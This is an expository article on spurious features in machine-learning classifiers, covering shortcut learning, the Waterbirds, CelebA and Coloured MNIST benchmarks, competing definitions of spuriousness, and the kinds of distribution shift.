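# Spurious features and distribution shift: how a change in a non-causal feature degrades predictions while the true label stays the same

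## How a classifier can be right for the wrong reason

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. The standard example is a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that tells photographs of cows from photographs of camels. People mostly photograph cows on green pasture and camels in the desert. A classifier trained on such pictures can do very well by ignoring the animal and answering "cow" when the ground is green and "camel" when it is beige. If a cow is standing in a desert, this classifier answers "camel", although the correct label is still "cow".

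Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) present this as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, with the cow on a sandy beach instead of in a desert. It is based on a real observation by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who show in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* how a commercial image-tagging service tagged three photographs of cows. For the cow on an alpine pasture, it gave "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one cow by the sea, the top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal, and for the other, the closest tag was "mammal".

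Beery and her co-authors also measured how much a classifier's error rate rises at new locations, using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when something warm or moving passes. Their classifier learned to name animals from pictures taken at ten locations in the American Southwest. It got 19.06% of pictures wrong when they came from the same locations on other days, and 41.04% wrong when they came from nine new locations in the same region, with much the same mix of animals. Some of that gap has nothing to do with scenery, since a new location can also bring different lighting and a different camera. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the error still more than doubled at new locations even with most of the background gone.

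### Labels, features and ordinary training

The *label* is the right answer for an input, such as "cow" for a photograph of a cow. A *feature* is any property of the input that a model could use to predict the label, from the colour of one patch to the outline of the whole animal. The animal's shape is a *core feature* because it determines the label or, in messier problems, has the same relationship to it in every setting. The background is a *spurious feature* because changing it would not change the label. (Researchers define "spurious" in several competing ways, which the next section compares.) A spurious feature that a model has learned to use is a *shortcut*. Researchers use these names inconsistently. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found work on the same problem under "dataset biases", "group robustness" and "simplicity bias", among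 others.

A *training set* is the collection of labelled examples from which a model learns. Statisticians treat it as a sample from a probability distribution, which specifies how often each combination of input and label occurs. The *deployment distribution* specifies the same for the cases the model is used on. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the two distributions. For example, a shift occurs when tourists start submitting pictures of cows on beaches.

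Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. The developer first picks a loss function ℓ, a number that is small when the model's prediction agrees with the label and large when it does not. Given n training examples with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and labels y₁, …, yₙ, and a model f with adjustable parameters θ, training searches for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

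$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In practice the computer takes a small batch of examples at a time and nudges θ in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, many thousands of times over. The formula contains no term for animals or for backgrounds. Every example has equal weight, and a feature is worth whatever it takes off the average. (Why training so often settles on the background, even when the shape would serve as well, is a separate question with a section of its own.)

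### Why the usual test misses the fault

Developers check a trained model on a *test set*, a batch of examples kept out of training and usually chosen at random from the full data. This exposes a model that has merely memorized its training pictures, because it does badly on new ones, but not a model that relies on the background. The test set has the same proportion of cows on grass as the training data, so the background works equally well in both.

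In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three also work on test images with the same arrangement, so a high score on those images does not show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network dropped to random guessing because it had been relying on position. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the intended rule, even though people would find it the obvious one.

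Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that tapped out the answers to sums, succeeded in much the same way. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching its questioner's posture to tell when to stop tapping. It answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when it could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when it could not. Machine-learning researchers now use "Clever Hans effect" as another name for the problem.

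Arjovsky and colleagues partly blame the practice of shuffling data. Data often come from distinct sources, or *environments*, such as different hospitals or cameras. MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, descends from an older collection in which different writers had worked under different conditions. Its makers shuffled the images so that the training and test parts would contain similar mixes of writers. This makes the two parts comparable, but it also discards the evidence of which patterns hold from one writer to the next, which a developer would need to separate stable patterns from spurious ones.

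### Four groups and the worst of them

Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. In the *aligned* groups, cows on grass and camels on sand, the background points to the right label. In the *conflicting* groups, cows on sand and camels on grass, it points to the wrong one. These terms are adapted from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which calls an example "bias-aligned" if the unintended rule classifies it correctly and "bias-conflicting" if it does not. Other papers use the terms "majority" and "minority" groups, because aligned examples are usually more common.

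Suppose a test set contains 500 cows and 500 camels, and 95% of each appear against their usual background. One classifier uses only the background. Another uses only the animal's shape and misclassifies 5% of the pictures of each animal, whether the background is usual or unusual, because some animals are blurred or far away.

| Group | Photographs | Accuracy by background | Accuracy by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
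| Cows on grass (aligned) | 475 | 100% | 95% |
| Camels on sand (aligned) | 475 | 100% | 95% |
| Cows on sand (conflicting) | 25 | 0% | 95% |
| Camels on grass (conflicting) | 25 | 0% | 95% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 95% | 95% |

The two classifiers have the same average accuracy but differ in *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy on any single group. It is 0% for the first classifier and 95% for the second.

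The measure also has a useful mathematical property. Average accuracy is a weighted mean of the group accuracies,

$$\text{Acc} = \sum_{g} p_g \,\text{Acc}_g ,$$

where p_g is the share of cases that fall in group g. A weighted mean cannot be lower than its smallest term. So if deployment changes only the shares p_g, accuracy can never drop below worst-group accuracy, however the shares change. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use the equivalent fact about losses to justify training against the worst group. The floor holds only for new mixtures of the old groups. A cow on snow belongs to none of the four, and the calculation gives no assurance about it.

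A test set from the same source can expose a classifier's reliance on the background if somebody has recorded the background of every picture and the set contains enough pictures where the background conflicts with the label. If every cow in the set stands on grass, there are no pictures of cows on sand on which to measure accuracy. Somebody also has to suspect the background in the first place. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper about one of the remedies, concedes that this may be quite difficult in real applications.

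### Three standard test beds

Much of the research uses a few datasets in which the experimenters know the spurious feature in advance. Sagawa and colleagues built the best known, *Waterbirds*, by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new scenes. The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins and mallards, and "landbird" for every other species. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

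The training set has 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) lists these four sizes in an order that does not match its list of group names. The assignment given here is the only one that agrees with the original paper, where the group of 56 is waterbirds on land and 5% of each kind of bird appears on the wrong background.

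In the validation set (which developers use to choose settings) and the test set, unlike in the training set, half the birds of each kind are on water and half on land, so there are enough of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the groups by their shares in the training set, so their figure describes performance on data like the training data. By that measure, ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, reached 97.3% after ordinary training, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. It classified every training image correctly, so this gap between groups did not appear in the training results.

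The second test bed, from the same paper, uses *CelebA*, a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender as the dataset records it. Blond women and non-blond men form the aligned groups. The conflicting groups are non-blond women and blond men, and *Just Train Twice* notes that there are far fewer blond men. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 (about 0.85%) show blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

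CelebA uses real photographs rather than composites, which makes it more realistic but harder to interpret. The experimenters could not create more images of blond men to balance the test set. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, also point out that groups in real data can differ in ways other than the spurious feature. For instance, one group may contain more wrong labels. Some of the errors behind the 41.1% may therefore have causes other than gender. In Waterbirds, the experimenters chose the backgrounds themselves, so we can more safely attribute errors to the background.

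*Coloured MNIST*, the third, comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, who made it from the handwritten digits in four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label.
3. Copy the final label to get a colour code, and flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.
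4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The conflicting cases therefore make up 20% and 10% of the two training environments and 90% of the test environment. A rule that uses colour alone is right 80% and 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. A rule that reads the digit perfectly is right 75% of the time everywhere, because the second step flips a quarter of the labels. Ordinary training produced a model with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The same kind of network, given the images without colour, scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

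Coloured MNIST differs from Waterbirds in two ways that affect how to read later results. The coloured MNIST test set reverses the link between colour and label, whereas the Waterbirds test set removes the link between background and label, so a rule based only on background would still get half the pictures right. Also, the bird fully determines the label in Waterbirds, but in the coloured MNIST training data, colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does, so training a model to minimise its error favours colour over shape.

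or rather, a model that training has fitted to the average loss and nothing else, has good reason to end up with colour.

Nam and colleagues use a different dataset with nearly the same name. The task is to identify the digit itself, and between 95% and 99.5% of the training images have the colour that goes with their digit. They tested on images in which colour and digit are unrelated. A network trained on images without the colour link scored 96.41%. Networks given ordinary training scored 77.63% when 95% of the training images had the matching colour, and 35.34% when 99.5% did.

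## What makes a feature spurious

Researchers call colour the spurious feature in coloured MNIST, even though it predicts the training labels better than the digit does. Predictive accuracy on the training data therefore can't determine whether a feature is spurious. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a spurious feature, which differ on some ordinary cases.

### Changing the feature and watching the label

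In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if neither causes the other. It may arise by chance or because a third variable causes both. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) gives the example of storks, whose numbers correlate with the human birth rate. A program could predict births from stork numbers fairly well, but releasing more storks would not increase births.

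Releasing the storks is an *intervention*: somebody sets one thing by hand, and the question is what else changes. The causal definition of a spurious feature applies the same test to a model's input. Write Y(a) for the label that a case would have if somebody set the feature to the value a. The feature is spurious if it correlates with the label in the data and yet

$$Y(a) = Y(a') \quad \text{for all values } a, a'.$$

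*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with a program that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. Suppose reviewers mostly praise pizza and mostly complain about sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label. But changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the sushi was amazing" leaves the sentence positive, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. So "pizza" is spurious and "amazing" is not, although both words correlate with the label.

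Eisenstein was responding to Gardner and colleagues, who had proposed a definition of spuriousness that doesn't refer to causes. For them, any single word that correlates with the label is spurious, because context can always reverse what a word contributes. Under this definition, "amazing" is as spurious as "pizza" if both correlate with the label. Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common. Half the sentences with "wasn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious", so neither word predicts the label by itself, even though changing either one flips the label.

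The word "not" is harder to classify as spurious. In natural language inference, a program decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers have listed negation words as spurious features because they correlate with contradiction, partly because the people who wrote the examples often produced a contradiction by negating the original sentence. But Joshi, Pan and He (2022) point out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that nobody can tell whether "the differential will not grow" contradicts another sentence without reading the "not".

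Joshi and colleagues describe each feature by two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to a case with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, while "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. They define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, so "not" is spurious even though readers rely on it. They concede that this may be too strict, since context can alter the effect of nearly any feature. *Probing the Probes* (2025) instead defines a feature as spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it, which usually excludes "not".

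### When the label causes the input

The intervention test assumes that the input influences the label. Schölkopf and colleagues call predicting an effect from its cause *causal prediction*, and predicting a cause from its effect *anti-causal prediction*. Reading handwriting is anti-causal, because a person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand, which produces the image. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that classifiers seemed to be solving anti-causal problems more often than causal ones.

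Here the intervention test gives an absurd result. If somebody rubs out part of the 7 so that it looks like a 1, the writer still meant a 7, so the shape of the digit would count as spurious. Eisenstein instead proposes intervening on the label and checking whether the feature changes. If the writer had meant a 1, the strokes would have been different but the paper would have been the same colour, so the colour is spurious and the strokes are not.

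The causal direction between the label and the features is not always clear. Eisenstein notes that a reviewer may have written the text to express an opinion they already had, or an annotator may have read the text and chosen the label. The cow photographs have the same ambiguity, because "cow" can mean the animal in front of the camera, which caused the shape in the picture, or the word an annotator picked after seeing that shape.

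### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, place the requirement on the model instead of the feature. Let Z be some aspect of the input that should not matter, and X(z) the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z'.$$

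The definition doesn't provide a way to choose Z. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and the analyst has to make that judgment before applying the mathematics.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each input, so nobody can check the equation directly without rewriting the inputs. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what an invariant model must look like in ordinary data, which depends on the direction of causation. In one of their examples, a model predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it helpful, and Z is whether the review is favourable. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. In the other, a model predicts a film review's star rating from its text, and Z is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text.

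In both examples, an invariant model can use only W, the part of the text that Z does not affect. In the helpfulness example, W influences the votes, and Z correlates with the votes through some common cause. W and Z need not correlate with each other just because both are related to the votes, so W is independent of Z, and the model's output must be too. Predicted helpfulness should therefore have the same distribution among favourable and unfavourable reviews.

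In the film example, the rating influences W, and the rating also correlates with genre. Suppose reviewers like 80% of comedies and 50% of romances. Even a perfect model that makes no use of genre will then predict more high ratings for comedies. The difference has to disappear only among reviews with the same true rating. In symbols, with ⊥ for "is independent of" and a bar for "given", the conditions are

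$$f(X) \perp Z \;\;\text{(causal)}, \qquad f(X) \perp Z \mid Y \;\;\text{(anti-causal)}.$$

A developer who applied the causal condition to the film ratings would reject the perfect model. The causal condition also assumes that a common cause links Z to the label. If the link comes only from how the reviews were selected, the anti-causal condition applies instead, provided that the association is "purely spurious", meaning that the rest of the text adds no information about the label once Z and W are known.

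A model can satisfy the right independence condition without being invariant, although failing the condition does rule out invariance. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and Z is 0 or 1. Switching Z from 0 to 1 turns "no" into "yes" for half the inputs and "yes" into "no" for the other half. The model answers "yes" 50% of the time at both values of Z, so its output is independent of Z even though every answer would flip. A model whose answers never flip can produce the same statistics. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of independence conditions limits how many of a yes-or-no model's answers would change when Z changes.

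They also find that invariance can be too strict a requirement. If Z causally affects every part of the input and all the variables are discrete, then in almost all causal models the only invariant predictor makes the same prediction for every input.

### The best predictor for the worst case

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, define spurious features without any causal vocabulary. They begin with a family 𝔻 of distributions that the classifier might meet, and look for the classifier h* whose worst error across the family is lowest:

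$$h^* = \arg\min_{h} \; \max_{D \in \mathbb{D}} \; L_D(h)$$

Here L_D(h) is the share of cases from distribution D that h gets wrong. The features that h* uses are the core features ("invariant" in their terms), and all others are spurious. So the background is spurious if changing it alone never changes the output of h*.

This definition is precise, but which features count as spurious depends on which environments 𝔻 includes. In coloured MNIST, the test environment reverses the link between colour and label. If 𝔻 includes that environment as well as the two training environments, the best rule h* uses the digit's shape and ignores colour, so colour is spurious. With only the two training environments in 𝔻, h* uses colour, because colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time, against 75% for shape. Since h* then ignores shape, the definition classes shape as spurious.

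*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) defines spurious features using a single "ideal" distribution instead of a family of distributions. In the ideal distribution, every spurious condition occurs equally often with every label, so there are as many cows on sand as on grass. The robust features are the smallest summary of the input that keeps all the information useful for predicting the label in this distribution. A model has learned something spurious if its features contain information that this summary does not determine. For instance, knowing that a picture shows a horse does not determine whether the horse is on a race track or a beach. To construct the ideal distribution, someone must first list the conditions to balance, which already requires deciding what is spurious.

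### "Non-predictive" features that predict

A spurious feature can predict the label in the training data. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water backgrounds are waterbirds, compared with less than 2% of the birds on land backgrounds. The survey by Ye and colleagues defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, which, taken literally, excludes the field's own examples. The definition also conflicts with the survey's explanation of the failures, which is that a model may use the attribute to predict the label.

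The definition also fails if "non-predictive" means only that the attribute does not determine the label. This may be the intended meaning, since the formal definition adds that the same attribute occurs with more than one label in the training set. In the experiment with stars and moons by Geirhos and colleagues, each position occurred with only one shape in training, so position would not count as spurious, even though the network relied on it. In coloured MNIST, the digit's shape would count as spurious, because every digit occurs with both labels. The most charitable reading is that the attribute stops being predictive when the data shift. Ye and colleagues do say that these features tend to change with shifts in real data, but the definition then needs a list of shifts, just as the worst-case definition needs a family.

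### What researchers appeal to in practice

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers use the word "spurious". They searched Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free PDF. They screened a random 200, found 49 relevant, and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. From these 65 papers they developed four "pragmatic frames", or kinds of reason for objecting to a correlation. They then screened the remaining 513 and found another 222 relevant papers, for a final sample of 287.

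| Frame | Papers | A model should use only correlations that ... |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | 126 (44%) | hold on unseen data |
| Relevance | 104 (36%) | are relevant to the task |
| Harmfulness | 80 (28%) | are not socially or ethically harmful |
| Human-likeness | 53 (18%) | a person would use for the same task |

Some papers fall under more than one frame. Only 12 of the 287, or 4%, gave a causal account.

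These figures describe the reasons researchers give, which are not always their definitions. Bell and Wang illustrate relevance with a line from Joshi and colleagues, who define spuriousness with a causal model, and harmfulness with a line from Nagarajan and colleagues, who define spuriousness by the worst case. So the figures don't show that 96% of the papers lack an exact definition.

Bell and Wang object to each frame, mostly because it hides a choice. Their example for relevance is a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, of a person holding up a tench. Only the fish counts as "relevant", because ImageNet has a category for tench and none for anglers. No correlation holds in every possible distribution, so the generalizability frame would make all correlations spurious unless researchers specify where a correlation must hold, which they rarely do. The human-likeness frame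 assumes that people all perceive things the same way, but some findings on visual perception differ substantially between societies. Developers also often want a system that outperforms people.

A feature can be considered spurious because using it causes harm, even if its correlation with the label is real. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups correlate with abusive language. A filter that uses this correlation will also flag harmless posts in which people mention their own identity.

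### Four hard cases

The table applies four of the definitions to features that are useful but do not cause their labels. "Yes" means the feature is spurious under that definition.

| Feature and label | Changing the feature leaves the label alone | Neither causes the other | Best worst-case predictor ignores it | Literally "non-predictive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight, for the tide | Yes | Yes | No, on ordinary nights | No |
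| Fever, for an infection | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hospital marker, for pneumonia | Yes | Yes | Depends on the hospitals | No |
| Background, for a half-hidden cow | Yes | Arguable | Depends on the places | No |

The table has no column for counterfactual invariance because the analyst decides which features count as spurious under that criterion. If the analyst chooses any of these features as Z, the model's predictions must not depend on it.

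Bell and Wang use the moon to show that a spurious correlation can be stable. The tidal range and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon's phase. Lighting a lamp on the beach does not change the tide, so brightness is spurious in the causal sense, but a model could still predict the tides reasonably well from it. The model would have to learn that tides are large on both the brightest and the darkest nights, because the range peaks at full moon and new moon. Requiring counterfactual invariance would make the model useless, because brightness is its only input and it would have to give the same prediction every night. The worst-case definition permits using brightness as long as 𝔻 contains ordinary nights, though including nights with heavy cloud or street lamps could change that.

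Fever is an effect of infection. A drug that lowers the fever does not remove the infection, so fever fails the intervention test and counts as spurious, even though doctors have good reason to use it in diagnosis. Under Eisenstein's reversed test, fever is not spurious, because a patient without the infection would probably not have had the fever. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, calls a correlation spurious only if it reflects no real causal relationship, so fever is not spurious under this looser definition either.

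How strongly a fever indicates infection depends on how common the infection is. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that in anti-causal problems the chance of the input given the label can stay fixed while the chance of the label given the input changes. Suppose that 80% of infected patients have a fever and 10% of the others do. If half of all patients are infected, a patient with a fever has an 89% chance of being infected. If 2% are infected, the chance is 14%. The rule "infected if feverish" is still right for 80% of infected patients and 90% of the others, so it is right for at least 80% of patients at any level of infection. If fever is the only input, a rule that ignores it must give everyone the same answer, which could be wrong for everyone. Fever is therefore still a core feature under the worst-case definition.

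The hospital marker comes from a study by Zech and colleagues, which Bell and Wang discuss. A model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to recognize the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position varied slightly between hospitals, so it helped predict how common the disease was. Moving the token does not change whether a patient has pneumonia. But prevalence is real evidence, which doctors also use, so the token can improve predictions while the hospitals' habits and mix of patients stay the same. If 𝔻 includes a hospital that places its token differently, or one where prevalence has changed, the best worst-case predictor may have to ignore the token.

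With the half-hidden cow, the numbers make the conflict plain. Suppose the visible part of the animal gives the right answer 60% of the time, and the background is right between 70% and 95% of the time, depending on the region. The best worst-case predictor then goes by the background. If 𝔻 also includes a region where the background is right only 10% of the time, the best choice is to go by the animal and accept 60%. The causal definition makes the background spurious in both situations, since repainting the field does not alter the animal. A person looking at the picture would certainly use the field, so human-likeness favours the background. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the general problem: an invariant model can discard information that would have helped in every setting. (Whether a model should discard it is the subject of a later section.)

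If effects can count as causal, as the looser definition allows for fever, then grass may count as causal too. A cow is usually on grass because it is a cow, and if the farmer had kept camels, the picture might well have shown sand. Fever and grass differ in stability. An infection tends to produce fever at similar rates in different clinics, whereas the share of cows on grass depends on the climate, the farming and where people take photographs. Eisenstein gives a reason to expect causal relationships to be more stable: a shift usually changes only a few parts of a system, and is more likely to change how often things occur together than how one produces another. A feature being non-causal is therefore a warning sign, but the moonlight example shows that it doesn't prove the feature unreliable.

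Researchers can also call a feature spurious when it affects the label. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) train models, partly on website votes, to predict which texts people will prefer. They treat the time of day of a post as a possible spurious variable because it lies outside the text. But the time of posting very plausibly affects the number of votes, and therefore the label, because more people are online at some hours. It is spurious only because Spangher and colleagues want the votes to measure how good the writing is. They acknowledge that whether such an influence is illegitimate depends on what one is trying to measure, and that statistics can't settle this.

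## What changes and what stays fixed when the data shift

A model that relies on a spurious feature can work well for years if the data never change. To describe the changes that break it, write x for the whole input, such as a photograph, y for its label and z for the spurious feature, which is one aspect of x. The joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y), splits into two factors in two ways:

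$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

P(x) is how often each photograph appears, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the photograph. P(y) is how common each animal is, and P(x|y) describes what photographs of each animal look like.

Researchers usually name a shift after the factor that changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a paper on estimating how common each class is, lists covariate shift, label shift (under the name "prior probability shift") and concept shift. Defining correlation shift also requires z. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a shift in which P(y|z) changes while P(x|y,z) does not, although in that paper z can be any part of the input.

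| Shift | Changes | Stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | Users send in more pictures from dusk. |
| Label | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | A camel farm joins, and nine pictures in ten now show camels, on the usual backgrounds. |
| Concept | $P(y\mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | The operator creates a category for bulls, so pictures of bulls lose the label "cow". |
| Correlation | $P(y\mid z)$ | $P(x\mid y,z)$ | Half the cows now stand on sand and half the camels on grass, instead of 5% of each. |

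In the concept-shift example, the right answer for a given photograph changes. In the other three, a picture of a cow keeps its label.

If P(x|y,z) stays fixed, cows on sand become more common but look the same as before. Worst-group accuracy is a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy after the shift only under this assumption.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, propose a measure of correlation shift. With p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution, and a sum in place of their integral, it is

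$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{z}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y}\big|\,p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\,\big| ,$$

where z runs over the non-causal features that occur in both distributions. They assume that the mix of labels is the same in both, since a change in the mix would also move P(y|z). The correlation shift in the table scores 0.45. Coloured MNIST scores 0.75 if colour is z and the two training environments are pooled in equal parts.

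*OoD-Bench* distinguishes *diversity shift*, in which non-causal features such as snow behind a cow occur in only one of the distributions, from *correlation shift*, in which non-causal features found in both are related differently to the label. By its estimates, coloured MNIST and a modified CelebA mostly show correlation shift, while the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues mostly show diversity shift. The errors at new camera locations are therefore probably due more to unfamiliar scenery than to familiar scenery that now appears with different animals.

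### Two meanings of "the true label is unchanged"

"The true label stays the same" can mean two things, and one can be true when the other is false. It can mean that the label of a single case wouldn't change, as repainting the background in the intervention test would leave this cow a cow. It can also mean that P(y|x) is the same in training and deployment, so that anyone who sees the whole photograph should give each label the same probability in both.

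Both are true when the core feature determines the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, write s(x) for such a feature and derive

$$p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y\mid s(x)) = p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x).$$

Once the viewer has seen the whole animal, the background adds no information about the label, so a change in the background's association with the label cannot alter P(y|x). Only P(x) changes, because pictures of cows on sand become more common. But P(cow | grass) does change, falling from 95% to 50% in the table's example. The same change is therefore a covariate shift for the whole photograph and a correlation shift for the background. This overlap makes the literature confusing. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covers covariate shift (as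 "individual selection bias") and spurious correlation under separate headings. Its example of spurious correlation is Waterbirds, but the bird determines the label in that dataset, so the shift is also a covariate shift.

When the core feature is noisy, P(y|x) changes too. Suppose fog hides most of the animal, and let s be the visible outline. If outline and background are unrelated among pictures of the same animal, Bayes' rule gives the odds of "cow" as a product of three ratios:

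$$\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid s,z)}{P(\text{camel}\mid s,z)}=\frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{camel})}\cdot\frac{P(s\mid\text{cow})}{P(s\mid\text{camel})}\cdot\frac{P(z\mid\text{cow})}{P(z\mid\text{camel})}.$$

Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and a photograph shows an animal on sand with an outline three times as common among cows as among camels. In training, 5% of cows and 95% of camels stand on sand, so the odds of "cow" are 3 × 5/95, or 3/19, and its probability is about 14%. In deployment, half of each stand on sand, so the odds are 3 × 1 and the probability is 75%. The best prediction for the same photograph changes from "camel" to "cow", although changing the background would not change which animal it shows.

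In the clear photograph, an outline that only cows have makes the middle ratio infinite, and no finite value of the other two can outweigh it. Label shift changes the first ratio, which is why a feverish patient in the earlier example was less likely to be infected when infection was rare. If fever always meant infection, the chance would have stayed at 100%.

The makers of Coloured MNIST deliberately made the core feature noisy by flipping a quarter of the labels. For a green 7 in training, the digit is evidence for label 1 and the colour is evidence for label 0. The probability that the label is 1 is 43% in one training environment, 25% in the other and 96% in the test environment. Predicting 0 for green 7s is therefore the best choice in training, but it is wrong 96% of the time in the test environment. Recolouring an image would not change its label, because the makers assigned the label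 before they chose the colour.

Puli and colleagues note that shortcut learning is well studied in cases like this one, where the Bayes-optimal predictor (the one with the lowest possible error on the training distribution) uses the shortcut. They argue that in Waterbirds and CelebA, the core feature determines the label, so a model could reach zero loss without the shortcut. Networks still use the shortcut in these datasets, so their reliance on it must come from training.

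P(y|x) is hard to compare across two distributions because it is undefined in training for any photograph that never occurs there. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) avoids this problem by matching training inputs with deployment inputs so that the total distance between them is as small as possible (an "optimal transport" problem), then comparing the labels within each matched pair. The result must therefore depend on how one measures distance. If the distance mostly reflects the background, a deployment picture of a cow on sand could be matched with a training picture of a camel on sand, and the method would report a change in labelling where none had occurred.

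### Learning the background under covariate shift alone

One might hope that a model is safe as long as P(y|x) stays fixed. Zhou and colleagues prove that it need not be. Let T_ideal stand for their robust features, the smallest summary of the input that keeps all its information about the label in the balanced ideal distribution, and T_train for the smallest such summary in the training distribution. They assume covariate shift only: P(y|x) is the same in both distributions for every input that occurs in training. Their theorem is

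$$H_{\text{train}}\big(T_{\text{train}}(X)\mid T_{\text{ideal}}(X)\big)=0 .$$

H is conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one quantity when another is known. The equation means that T_ideal determines T_train on the training inputs, so on those inputs T_train contains nothing beyond the robust features.

T_ideal keeps all the information an input contains about its label under the ideal distribution. Since P(y|x) is the same for the training inputs, T_ideal also keeps all the information they contain about their labels. T_train is by definition the smallest summary that does so, and the smallest such summary can always be computed from any other. Hence T_train is a function of T_ideal on the training data.

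The problem is that T_train depends on the training distribution. Suppose the training set has only cows on grass and camels on sand. "Grass or sand" then works as T_train because it predicts every label, and the animal also determines the ground. Under the ideal distribution, knowing the animal doesn't help to guess the ground, so one bit of uncertainty about the ground remains. By Zhou and colleagues' definition, the summary therefore contains a spurious feature, although no picture's label has changed.

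Zhou and colleagues add a corollary that limits the result. If every input that occurs in the ideal distribution also occurs in training, however rarely, then T_train is robust as well. Waterbirds does contain birds on the wrong background. With unlimited data of that kind, the smallest summary would be the bird alone, so the theorem does not explain why networks trained on Waterbirds use the background. They reply, correctly, that real datasets never cover every possible input, but this moves part of the explanation from the distribution to the finite sample. The theorem also describes ideal summaries, not what a trained network contains. They argue that ordinary training approximately finds such summaries, but this argument requires further assumptions.

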